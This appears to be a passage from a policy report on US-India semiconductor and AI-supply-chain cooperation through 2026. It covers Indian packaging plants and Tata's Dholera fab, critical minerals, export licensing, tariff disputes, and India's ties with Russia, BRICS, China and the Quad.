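Micron's plant in Sanand, Gujarat, reduces dependence on East Asia for packaging but not for fabrication. Every chip has to be packaged somewhere, so Micron has mostly moved an existing stage of production to India rather than added a new one, though some wafers now have to travel further. If an earthquake closed one of its packaging plants elsewhere in Asia, Micron could send more wafers to Sanand. But if a blockade stopped shipments from Taiwan, Sanand would run short of Taiwanese wafers once it had used up its stock.

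That could change as Micron builds in America. Its long-term goal is to make 40 percent of its DRAM there, and it expects the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in 2027. A wafer could then go from Idaho to Gujarat and on to a customer without passing through East Asia. This would be the clearest example yet of the supply chain both governments say they want. Micron could confirm this by publishing how many of the wafers used at Sanand come from American fabs.

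The plant would still depend on East Asia for much of its equipment and many of its materials. According to Electronics For You, none of the mission's twelve approved projects makes the specialised machines, chemicals or materials that chip plants use. Lacking a resin can stop a packaging line just as lacking wafers can, which is a good reason for Semicon 2.0 to subsidise suppliers.

### India's other packaging plants

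Nine of the twelve approved projects were packaging plants. The independent analyst Arun Mampazhy told Business Today that this was both a success and a weakness, because the programme had become too heavy on packaging. The main projects, with Tata's fab for comparison, stood as follows at the end of 2026.

| Project | Owner | Cost | State of work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanand, Gujarat | Micron | $2.75 billion | Producing since February | Tens of millions of chips in 2026 |
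| Sanand, Gujarat | Kaynes | 33 billion rupees | Producing since March | About 6 million chips a day planned |
| Sanand, Gujarat | CG Semi, led by CG Power with Japan's Renesas | $870 million | Producing since July | 200 million chips a year at launch |
| Jagiroad, Assam | Tata Electronics | 270 billion rupees ($3.2 billion) | Pilot production in October | 48 million chips a day planned |
| Dholera, Gujarat (fab) | Tata Electronics, with technology from Taiwan's PSMC | 910 billion rupees ($11 billion) | Advanced construction | Up to 50,000 wafers a month planned |

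The figure for CG Semi's launch comes from *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026). Two smaller plants, CDIL's in Punjab and Suchi Semicon's in Gujarat, began commercial production in September, according to *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026).

Chip counts are hard to compare because a chip can be a simple power switch worth a few cents or a memory chip worth several dollars. Tata's Assam plant would package about 17.5 billion chips a year at full capacity, many times the number Micron expects in 2027, but its output would not necessarily be worth more. Revenue, or the number of chips of each type, would be a better measure.

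Tata announced its plant in Jagiroad, Assam, in 2024. The plant will use wire bonding, which connects a chip to its package with thin wires, and the more advanced flip-chip method, which turns the chip over and connects it through tiny solder bumps. Tata also plans a type of packaging that combines several components (Tata Group, 2024).

In June 2026 Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, said Tata's Jagiroad plant would export about 48 million chips a day from November, according to IANS's *Assam to Export 48 Million Chips Daily from November* (2026). In October he said Tata had completed the first clean room and begun pilot production, and that the plant would likely open officially in December or January, according to The Sentinel's *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December* (2026). The plant was still making trial batches a month before it was supposed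 to export at full capacity. A few months' delay is ordinary for a chip plant, but Sarma was mistaken to present the finished plant's capacity as its output in the first month.

Tata has already learned some of the work at a smaller packaging line in Vemagal, Karnataka, which had begun limited commercial shipments by May, according to CIO Insider (2026). It has also partnered with the Japanese company ROHM on car chips, and the Assam plant has reached its final qualification stages, according to domain-b's *Tata Electronics & Japan's ROHM partner for auto chips*. In qualification, a customer checks that packaged chips can survive heat, damp and vibration for the expected life of its product. Carmakers are especially strict because a failed chip can disable the brakes.

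### India's first large fab

Tata's Dholera fab would take India beyond packaging, but its schedule has slipped. When Modi laid the foundation stone in March 2024, Vaishnaw expected the fab to produce silicon in 2026, according to Clarke's *Tata's Indian fab to produce silicon in 2026, say reports*. The government now expects to commission the fab in 2028. Tata's leaders said it was on track to meet its commitments, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). Clarke also reported that public money was to cover 70 percent of the cost of the fab and the Assam plant.

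Tata had publicly promised 28-nanometre chips, but *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that the company's fab will start with 90-nanometre technology, which the industry has used for more than twenty years. The Cabinet's release gives a range of 28 to 110 nanometres for the country's first fabs, so Tata could still move to 28 later.

Starting with 90 nanometres is probably sensible. A new workforce will ruin fewer wafers with a simpler process, and cars, power supplies and electricity meters still use such chips. But it limits what the fab can do for AI. In February Tata Electronics' chief executive, Randhir Thakur, told the New Delhi panel that the fab would produce "AI-specific chips", according to the transcript on dig.watch. At 28 nanometres or above, those could be simple chips that recognise a spoken command in a household device, or chips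 that manage a server's power supply, but not GPUs.

The fab will also have to compete with Chinese companies, which have greatly expanded their production of older chips. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought India should concentrate on older chips because a fab for them costs much less than one for the newest. But Chinese companies can sell at very low prices, and the equipment in many of their factories will already be paid off. Tata will need buyers willing to pay a little more for a supplier outside China.

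Nexperia may become one of those buyers. It plans to prepare Dholera to make its MOSFETs, the electronic switches that control power in cars and chargers. Nexperia is Dutch, but its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese, and a dispute over who controls Nexperia disrupted supplies to carmakers in 2025. American officials may ask where the chips go and who profits from them.

Dholera could eventually supply some of the wafers for Assam. If an average chip measured 10 square millimetres, a 300-millimetre wafer would hold roughly 7,000 of them. At full production, Dholera's 50,000 wafers a month would then provide almost 12 million chips a day, about a quarter of what the Assam plant could package. Smaller chips would narrow the gap, but Assam will probably still need foreign wafers.

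Most of Dholera's partners so far are Asian companies. Fujifilm plans to invest about 7 billion rupees in a materials factory there, and Sumitomo Chemical will supply photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings for wafers) and very pure chemicals. Jacobs Solutions, an engineering firm that will help train staff, was the only American company among the partners Tata announced at the Semicon India conference in September. Dholera is therefore making India less dependent on China mainly by tying it to Taiwan and Japan. This suits India, which wants several suppliers, and Washington, which has good relations with Taiwan and Japan.

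The mission has approved other kinds of fab. Crystal Matrix plans to make tiny light-emitting displays from gallium nitride at Dholera, and SiCSem will make power chips from silicon carbide in Odisha. The American company 3D Glass Solutions broke ground on an advanced packaging plant in Odisha in April. The plant is much smaller than Micron's but will bring a newer technology. India failed to secure another silicon fab, which would have used technology from Israel's Tower Semiconductor. Mampazhy thinks it would have complemented Tata's because Tower specialises in analogue chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage.

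### Critical minerals

A chip contains very small amounts of many minerals. Silicon comes from quartz, while gallium and germanium go into specialised chips for chargers, radar and fibre-optic cables. Factories polish wafers with cerium, a rare earth element. Refining is usually the weak point, because a country with plenty of ore may still have to send it abroad for processing.

| Mineral | What India has | Where it depends on others |
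|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Large deposits in beach sands; a state company, IREL, mines and separates some | China leads in refining and magnets |
| Gallium | A possible by-product of India's alumina refineries | China makes almost all of the world's supply |
| Germanium | A possible by-product of its zinc smelters | China is the largest refiner |
| Silicon | Quartz | Very pure silicon comes mainly from Germany, Japan and the United States |
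| Lithium, cobalt and nickel | Some deposits, but almost no production | Imports almost everything, mainly for batteries |

India has some of the world's largest rare earth deposits but mines less than 1 percent of world output, partly because its main ore, monazite, contains radioactive thorium, which has led the government to tightly control who may mine it. India depends on Chinese supplies. In April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Indian carmakers had trouble getting magnets for electric vehicles.

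In January 2025 the Indian government approved a National Critical Mineral Mission with 163 billion rupees of public spending over seven years. In November it added a 73-billion-rupee scheme for factories that could make 6,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets a year. Both will help makers of cars and wind turbines much more than chip plants.

Gallium may be a better opportunity for chips. China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since 2023. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of newly produced gallium a year, so a few Indian alumina refineries could supply a noticeable share. They would need extraction equipment and a buyer who guaranteed a minimum price, because China could otherwise undercut them until they stopped producing. Crystal Matrix will need gallium for its displays and could be an early, though small, customer.

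Joint work with the United States has barely begun. The statement that launched TRUST in 2025 included a Strategic Mineral Recovery initiative to extract lithium, cobalt and rare earths from the waste of aluminium plants, coal mines and oil fields. This suits India, which has a lot of such waste and would not need to open new mines. In June 2026 Indian officials met officials from the U.S. Commerce and Energy departments at a roundtable in Washington. Nagaraj Naidu of India's foreign ministry said the two countries were "moving from principles to projects", according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026), but none of the officials quoted named a refinery, a date or a sum of money. A single pilot plant, with an American company committed to buying its output, would be better evidence of progress.

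### Licences, profits and fear of another China

*The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation* (Mittal, May 2026), a Carnegie India commentary, describes three points of friction that remain despite high-level agreements.

Export licensing in both countries slows cooperation. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff and appears to spend much of their time on enforcement, so routine approvals for partners take longer. India created a specific category for emerging technologies, including advanced chips, only in October 2025 and offers few general exceptions. Mittal heard from industry that American companies get permission to bring equipment to India for a demonstration faster than Indian companies get permission to take theirs to America, and that the delay seems to come from Indian regulators. This suggests India could fix part of the problem without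 Washington's help.

Mittal proposes regular meetings between the licensing offices and a list of approved companies that could receive certain items without a new licence each time. American rules already allow this for "validated end-users", and Indian companies have been eligible since 2007, so the two governments could expand an existing system. Neither appears to have publicly announced a plan to do so for chips. The supply chain working group that the San Francisco Declaration proposed would be an obvious place to start work on one.

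The two governments have explained how cooperation helps security but have said less about how companies would profit from it. India mostly wants factories for older chips, while American companies expect better returns from advanced ones. Mittal suggests starting with co-production, in which an Indian company manufactures with an established foreign partner, and using the profits to fund joint development later. A young Indian company could survive a slow year of manufacturing much more easily than a failed research project.

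India has partly answered this point. In May, companies did not know what subsidies would follow the first phase. The government published the terms on August 31, and the mission is now accepting applications for factories, packaging plants and suppliers. It also lets Indian chip designers bid jointly with foreign companies.

The conditions on design subsidies could deter some Americans, however. Kotasthane explains that subsidised companies must keep their intellectual property in India and be owned and controlled by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin with overseas citizenship. For strategic chips, the company must share ownership of the design with C-DAC, a government research centre. An American investor could not move a subsidised start-up's patents to Delaware before selling the company.

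The United States has done less to bring India into the chip supply chain. A State Department fund created by the CHIPS Act began working with the India Semiconductor Mission in September 2024. The first stage, a study of India's chip industry, appears to be finished, but in May Mittal found no public commitment of money or projects to follow it.

Some Americans worry that India will acquire American technology, subsidise its own companies and eventually dominate the supply chain, as China has done in other industries. Indian executives say they have no such intention. The worry looks exaggerated for manufacturing, because India's first large fab will start with 90-nanometre chips, but more reasonable for design, where Indian engineers already work on the most advanced products.

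Officials have mainly offered reassurance. MeitY's Krishnan told the June roundtable that India was positioning itself as a "trusted and resilient partner". Mittal wants firmer measures, including agreed rules on who owns jointly developed inventions and ways for each side to see how the other uses its technology. Semicon 2.0's requirement to keep designs in India makes such rules more urgent. Indian officials see the requirement as a way to stop foreign buyers from taking publicly funded inventions out of the country, but a nervous American company could see it as the first step of the Chinese strategy.

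### What would show real integration

Ministers usually measure progress by approved plants and announced investment, but both can grow for years before customers receive many chips. Monthly shipments from each plant, by type of chip, would be a much better measure. In Assam, for example, they would show how quickly Tata moves from trial batches to 48 million chips a day.

Who buys the chips matters as much as how many are sold. If several American or Japanese carmakers qualified chips from Assam, they would be slow to switch, because testing another supplier takes time and money. Repeat orders would be stronger evidence than first orders, since a company may place a small order to please a government. For Dholera, the equivalent would be a customer committing to a large share of the fab's wafers before production began.

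American toolmakers could also show their commitment by keeping spare parts and technicians near Indian fabs. Applied Materials and Lam Research already employ engineers in Bengaluru, but a fab needs support nearby because a broken machine can idle the ones that follow it. Semicon 2.0 gives toolmakers a reason to buy parts locally. According to India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Ecosystem*, from the financial year 2028-29 the mission will pay companies that make or assemble equipment in India between 2 and 10 percent of the value of the parts they buy from Indian manufacturers, on top of 30 percent of their factory costs.

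The subsidy also covers refurbished machines, which suit a fab for older chips because they cost less. But American trade officials have complained that India requires import licences for refurbished industrial equipment. If both rules stay in force, one ministry could be subsidising machines that another makes difficult to import. Exempting approved chip plants from the licence requirement would help both Tata and American toolmakers at little cost to India.

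New investment at the current, lower subsidy rates would be the best test of whether India can compete. Governments paid 70 percent of the cost of Micron's Gujarat plant, but a similar plant would now get only 25 percent from the central government, plus whatever the state offered. If Micron expanded on those terms, it would probably be because Gujarat was a good place to package memory chips.

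## Trade disputes and India's ties with other powers

Political disputes have delayed some technology agreements between India and the United States, but most of the work has continued. From late August 2025, many Indian exports to the United States faced 50 percent tariffs. By mid-December, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced $67.5 billion of investment in India.

Disputes between the two countries did not cause India's two worst setbacks in access to American AI. The Biden administration capped India's GPU imports in January 2025, when relations were good, and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models applied to every foreign country.

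### Two timelines, February 2025 to December 2026

Drexel called the events of 2025 the largest rupture in U.S.-Indian relations in a quarter century. The table lists the disputes alongside the technology steps taken in the same months.

| Date | Trade and politics | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trade talks begin | The two leaders launch TRUST |
| April-May 2025 | Trump announces a 26 percent tariff on India, then suspends most of it; India and Pakistan fight for four days | Washington drops its cap on India's GPU imports |
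| July-August 2025 | A 25 percent tariff, then another 25 percent as a penalty for buying Russian oil | India launches a radar satellite built with NASA |
| September-October 2025 | A $100,000 charge for new skilled-worker visas | Google announces its Visakhapatnam centre; the defence ministers sign a ten-year framework |
| December 2025 | The 50 percent tariff continues; Russia's President Putin visits New Delhi | Microsoft and Amazon announce investments; Pax Silica starts without India; the TRUST roadmap falls due |
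| February 2026 | A trade framework; the oil penalty ends; the U.S. Supreme Court strikes down Trump's emergency tariffs; the Iran war begins | India joins Pax Silica; Micron opens its Gujarat plant |
| March 2026 | Washington opens a new tariff investigation | No major step |
| June 2026 | Officials call the trade deal nearly complete | Washington suspends Anthropic's models; the second Pax Silica summit |
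| October-November 2026 | The trade deal remains unsigned; Washington proposes a new tariff of up to 25 percent | The Quad announces money for AI; India signs the San Francisco Declaration |
| December 2026 | Trade talks continue | Helberg visits New Delhi |

India happened to launch the NASA satellite on July 30, 2025, the day Trump announced the 25 percent tariff, and Micron happened to open its plant on the day the Iran war began. The satellite took about a decade to build and the plant more than two years, so a single week's events were unlikely to stop either project.

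### Which delays were political?

Timing alone cannot show that a dispute delayed a step in technology cooperation. The evidence is stronger if other countries took the same step on schedule, or if the step went ahead once the dispute eased.

The most obvious political delay was to the Quad summit. India was due to host the four countries' leaders in 2025, but they did not meet in person between September 2024 and November 2026, when they gathered in Manila, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila*. Their foreign ministers kept meeting in the meantime, so the dispute mainly blocked meetings that both Trump and Modi had to attend.

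The dispute probably delayed India's entry into Pax Silica too. Washington launched the coalition while the 50 percent tariff was in force, and India joined 18 days after Trump announced a trade deal on February 2. But the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, had already said in January that India would be invited, and Helberg had said that the trade and supply chain talks were separate. A general improvement in relations may have produced both the deal and the invitation. India joined only ten weeks after the launch, and the coalition had no budget, so any delay probably did India little harm.

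Drexel thinks India lost more by missing out on the Technology Prosperity Deals that Washington signed with Japan, South Korea and Britain in autumn 2025. The deals covered AI exports, standards and infrastructure. All three countries had settled at least the outline of their trade terms with Trump, but India had not, and it got its AI Opportunity Partnership only after the February trade framework. Washington also paused the British deal in December 2025 over trade complaints, which showed that it was willing to use technology agreements as leverage.

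The missing TRUST roadmap is a weaker example because the trade dispute cannot explain why the roadmap had still not appeared ten months after the February framework.

Military cooperation continued through the worst months of the tariff dispute. The two governments signed their ten-year defence framework on October 31, 2025, and a week later India's state aircraft maker signed a contract with the American company GE for 113 fighter engines. The dispute evidently did not stop the two countries from doing business in some of their most sensitive technology.

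The scope of the 2025 tariffs explains much of this. They fell hardest on goods such as shrimp, clothing and jewellery, and exempted chips, smartphones and computers, including servers. They also did not apply to services such as software, so an American company that designed chips in Bengaluru or rented out computing power from Hyderabad paid nothing extra.

Visas affect technology companies more directly. Indians receive about 70 percent of H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2025 Trump imposed, initially for a year, a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the United States. A large chip company can avoid the fee by leaving an engineer in its Indian office, so the fee may move some design work to India. A small start-up or university laboratory without an Indian office cannot do this and would probably hire someone else.

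The Iran war did its damage mainly by raising prices, since India imports nearly all its oil, much of it from the Gulf. Jaishankar and Bean list the war, tariffs and the chip shortage among the conditions that made investment more uncertain. The war does not appear to have delayed any particular agreement, and India took part in the Pax Silica summit in June.

### A trade deal that is always nearly finished

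The two governments began negotiating a trade agreement in February 2025 and agreed on the framework for its first phase a year later, but changes in American tariffs reopened the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026). In the framework, the two sides also said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and other goods for data centres.

Officials have described the agreement as almost complete ever since:

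- On June 5, Trump said "we're gonna make a deal", as The Week's *US, India on cusp of trade deal* (2026) reported.
- On June 30, Gor said only the "last 1%" was left, according to India TV News' *Sergio Gor claims India-US trade deal nearing finish line* (2026).
- In October, India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that the first phase was final and that lawyers were drafting the text, according to Sahoo (2026), in *First Phase of India-US Trade Pact Finalised, Legal Drafting Underway*.
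- In early November, the White House listed India among the countries with which Trump had "secured" agreements, although nobody had signed this one, as IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) pointed out.
- On December 8, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said negotiators had completed most issues and hoped to resolve the rest within days, according to The New Indian Express' *India, US make further progress on trade deal, most negotiations completed* (2026).

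India had good reason to wait, because the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs that the trade deal was supposed to reduce. Until Washington replaced them, India could not tell what it would gain from a concession. INDIA New England News' *India-U.S. Trade Agreement Nears Completion as Tariff Uncertainty Delays Signing* (2026) attributed the delay in mid-November to that uncertainty. India also wanted lower American tariffs than competitors such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, according to Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026), and agriculture was still unsettled.

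A week later, on November 25, the U.S. Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 25 percent on Indian goods, or 17 percent if India signed an agreement that dealt with American complaints. The proposal followed an investigation that the Trade Representative's office had opened on March 11 (USTR, 2026), 19 days after India joined Pax Silica. In *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* (Dey, 2026), experts said that Washington was explicitly tying the lower rate to a deal. India kept negotiating but rejected the finding that it had excess manufacturing capacity.

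India's exports to the United States came to $87.3 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India-US Conclude Three-Day Trade Deal Negotiations*. If the tariff covered all of them, the 8-point difference between the two rates would add about $7 billion a year in duties, though exemptions would reduce that.

If it reaches a deal, India would pay a lower tariff than Vietnam's 20 percent but a higher one than the 15 percent for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (2026). The proposal also covers several of Washington's other Pax Silica partners, including Singapore, so it is poor evidence that Washington distrusts India in particular.

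The proposed U.S. tariffs on Indian goods could still hurt technology cooperation more than the 2025 tariffs did. IANS's *US proposes tariffs of up to 25 pc on Indian goods (Ld)* (2026) reported that the Trade Representative named information and communications technology among the sectors where Indian policies harmed American companies. The exemptions are not final, and hearings start on January 25.

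Suppose an Indian factory assembles an AI server rack worth $3 million from imported chips and ships it to Texas. Assembly adds less than 5 percent of the value, or less than $150,000. A 17 percent tariff on the whole rack would cost $510,000, more than three times the value the factory added. Without an exemption for servers, India could not build an export business in racks for American data centres, even with a signed trade deal.

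### Russia, BRICS and China

American officials worry that India finances Russia's war, that it will side with U.S. rivals in international groups, and, most importantly for AI, that Russia or China will get American technology through India.

India's purchases of Russian oil have affected U.S. tariffs far more than technology cooperation, and Washington does not appear to have refused a chip licence because of them. Russia supplied about a third of India's imported oil in 2025, up from very little before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. When Trump removed the tariff penalty for these purchases in February 2026, he said India had committed to stop buying Russian oil. Four weeks later, with the Iran war disrupting shipments from the Gulf, the U.S. Treasury gave Indian refiners a 30-day waiver to buy Russian oil already at sea.

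India argues that the penalty was unfair. In August 2025 its foreign ministry pointed out that America still bought Russian uranium and palladium, and that Europe still bought Russian gas. China bought more Russian oil than India did and faced no such penalty. India has the better argument on fairness, and the waiver strengthened it.

India's Russian weapons are a harder problem. Russia supplied 36 percent of India's arms imports in 2020-24, down from 72 percent a decade earlier, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. India also operates Russia's S-400 air defence system. When Turkey bought the S-400, Washington expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme because the system's radars could collect data on how to detect the aircraft. Trump spoke in February 2025 of eventually selling F-35s to India, but no sale has followed. American officers would have similar doubts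 about linking military AI to a network that includes Russian equipment. Those doubts would limit the defence part of the ORF America and SCSP Compact but would have little effect on a commercial data centre.

Indian companies have also sent restricted technology to Russia. In October 2024, Washington sanctioned 19 of them for supplying Russia with goods with military uses. The same month, Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia more than 1,100 Dell servers designed for advanced AI chips. Each server can hold eight GPUs, so the shipments could have included almost 9,000 GPUs, nearly a quarter as many as the IndiaAI pool has now.

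India usually says that it follows United Nations sanctions, not those of individual countries. This position is legally consistent but will not reassure American licensing officials. Indian customs officers could do more to reassure them by checking server exports and publishing the results. India has a strong interest in this because Washington cited the risk of diversion to justify its November licence rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

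India's membership in BRICS seems to matter least. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and now also includes Iran and the United Arab Emirates. India chairs it in 2026. In July 2025, Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on countries that supported the group's "anti-American policies", but membership has not reliably predicted which countries get American technology. The Emirates belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Singapore, which has no tie to BRICS, came under the new licence rule, but India did not.

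India's BRICS membership puts it on both sides of an argument about global AI governance. In July 2025 it joined the other BRICS leaders in calling for global AI governance centred on the United Nations. Seven months later it welcomed Kratsios to New Delhi, where he rejected global governance completely. India can defend both positions as [strategic autonomy], and neither commits it to do anything.

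India trades heavily with China despite friction between the two countries. It imported about $113 billion of Chinese goods in the year to March 2025, more than twice what it bought from the United States, and many were electronic parts that Indian factories need. Washington worries that Chinese equipment could give Beijing access to Indian networks, or that Chinese companies could use American chips in India.

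India's most convincing answer to American doubts is that it restricted Chinese technology without American prompting. After Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their border in 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Because India had its own reasons for these measures, it will probably keep them whatever happens to the trade deal.

### The Quad in late 2026

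The Quad is more active than it has been since 2024. Its foreign ministers met in Atlanta on October 31, 2026, for the third time that year, according to IANS's *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026). Its leaders met in Manila on November 17.

The Quad leaders' main decision on AI was to create a Super Intelligence Accelerator, which will fund and coordinate access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific. The name is American, and according to a footnote in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan.

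The four Quad governments intend to provide more than $85 million but did not say how much each would pay or how they would divide it (Jha, 2026, *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)*). At the average price in the IndiaAI pool, that sum would buy about seven times the GPU-hours that Indian projects had received by August, but it has to serve a whole region and also pay for technical assistance.

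The foreign ministers also agreed to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware before those weak points cause shortages. This could help India if the four governments share what they know about their own companies' stocks and suppliers. The United States separately committed $10 million to facilities in India and Southeast Asia that recover critical minerals from waste. A business forum will follow in early 2027.

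Undersea cables may be the most practical part of the agenda. The leaders welcomed new cables in the Indian Ocean, which data centres in Mumbai or Visakhapatnam would need to serve customers abroad. India could help by speeding up its own approvals. Jaishankar and Bean report that cable permits can take eight months, on top of project approvals that can take years.

The leaders condemned "economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions" without naming a country. They did not promise India any particular chips or models, and they planned no joint AI tests. Eight days later, Washington proposed its tariff on India.

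The statements were mostly about China. Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, notes that Japan was angry about Chinese limits on mineral exports and that Washington was gathering support against China's dominance in rare earths. U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless said that the Quad was "not an anti-China coalition". Chinese experts quoted by Deng and Chu (2026), in *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards*, doubted this and argued that the members' interests were diverging. The article appeared in the Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese state, but the experts are partly right about diverging interests. India and the United States both want other sources of minerals, but they are still arguing over tariffs on each other's goods.

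### China or private investment?

Cooperation between the United States and India has so far not weakened when either government has got on better with Beijing. It should weaken at such times if worry about China holds it together. Modi visited China in August 2025 for the first time in seven years, and Trump met Xi in South Korea on October 30. The American and Indian defence ministers signed their framework the next day. A year later, the Quad leaders met while Washington was preparing for more talks with China.

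Both governments worry about their dependence on China for minerals, and friendlier diplomacy does not remove that dependence. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to an International Energy Agency review that Helberg cited before his December visit. This shared concern arguably gives Washington and New Delhi a lasting reason to resume talks after a quarrel, but it did not prevent their quarrel in 2025. It also has not produced a promise of mutual defence. IANS's *India takes leadership role in US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026) reported that Helberg ruled out collective retaliation if a country used economic pressure against a Pax Silica member.

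Private investment explains more of what companies have built. Google has more employees in India than in any other foreign country, according to Jaishankar and Bean, and it would not abandon them over a tariff on goods such as shrimp. Pax Silica's new $250 million fund, whose investors include BlackRock and SoftBank, is one-sixtieth of what Google alone plans to spend in Visakhapatnam.

But companies could not have brought India into Pax Silica or revived the Quad. Helberg announced on his December visit that India and other members would lead the coalition's five working groups, when the trade deal was still unsigned and the tariff proposal was less than two weeks old. Business interests alone do not explain his announcement. Most likely, companies kept the work going in 2025, and concern about China gave the governments a reason to repair the relationship in 2026.

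Private investment also cannot protect India from an American export control, as the June suspension showed.
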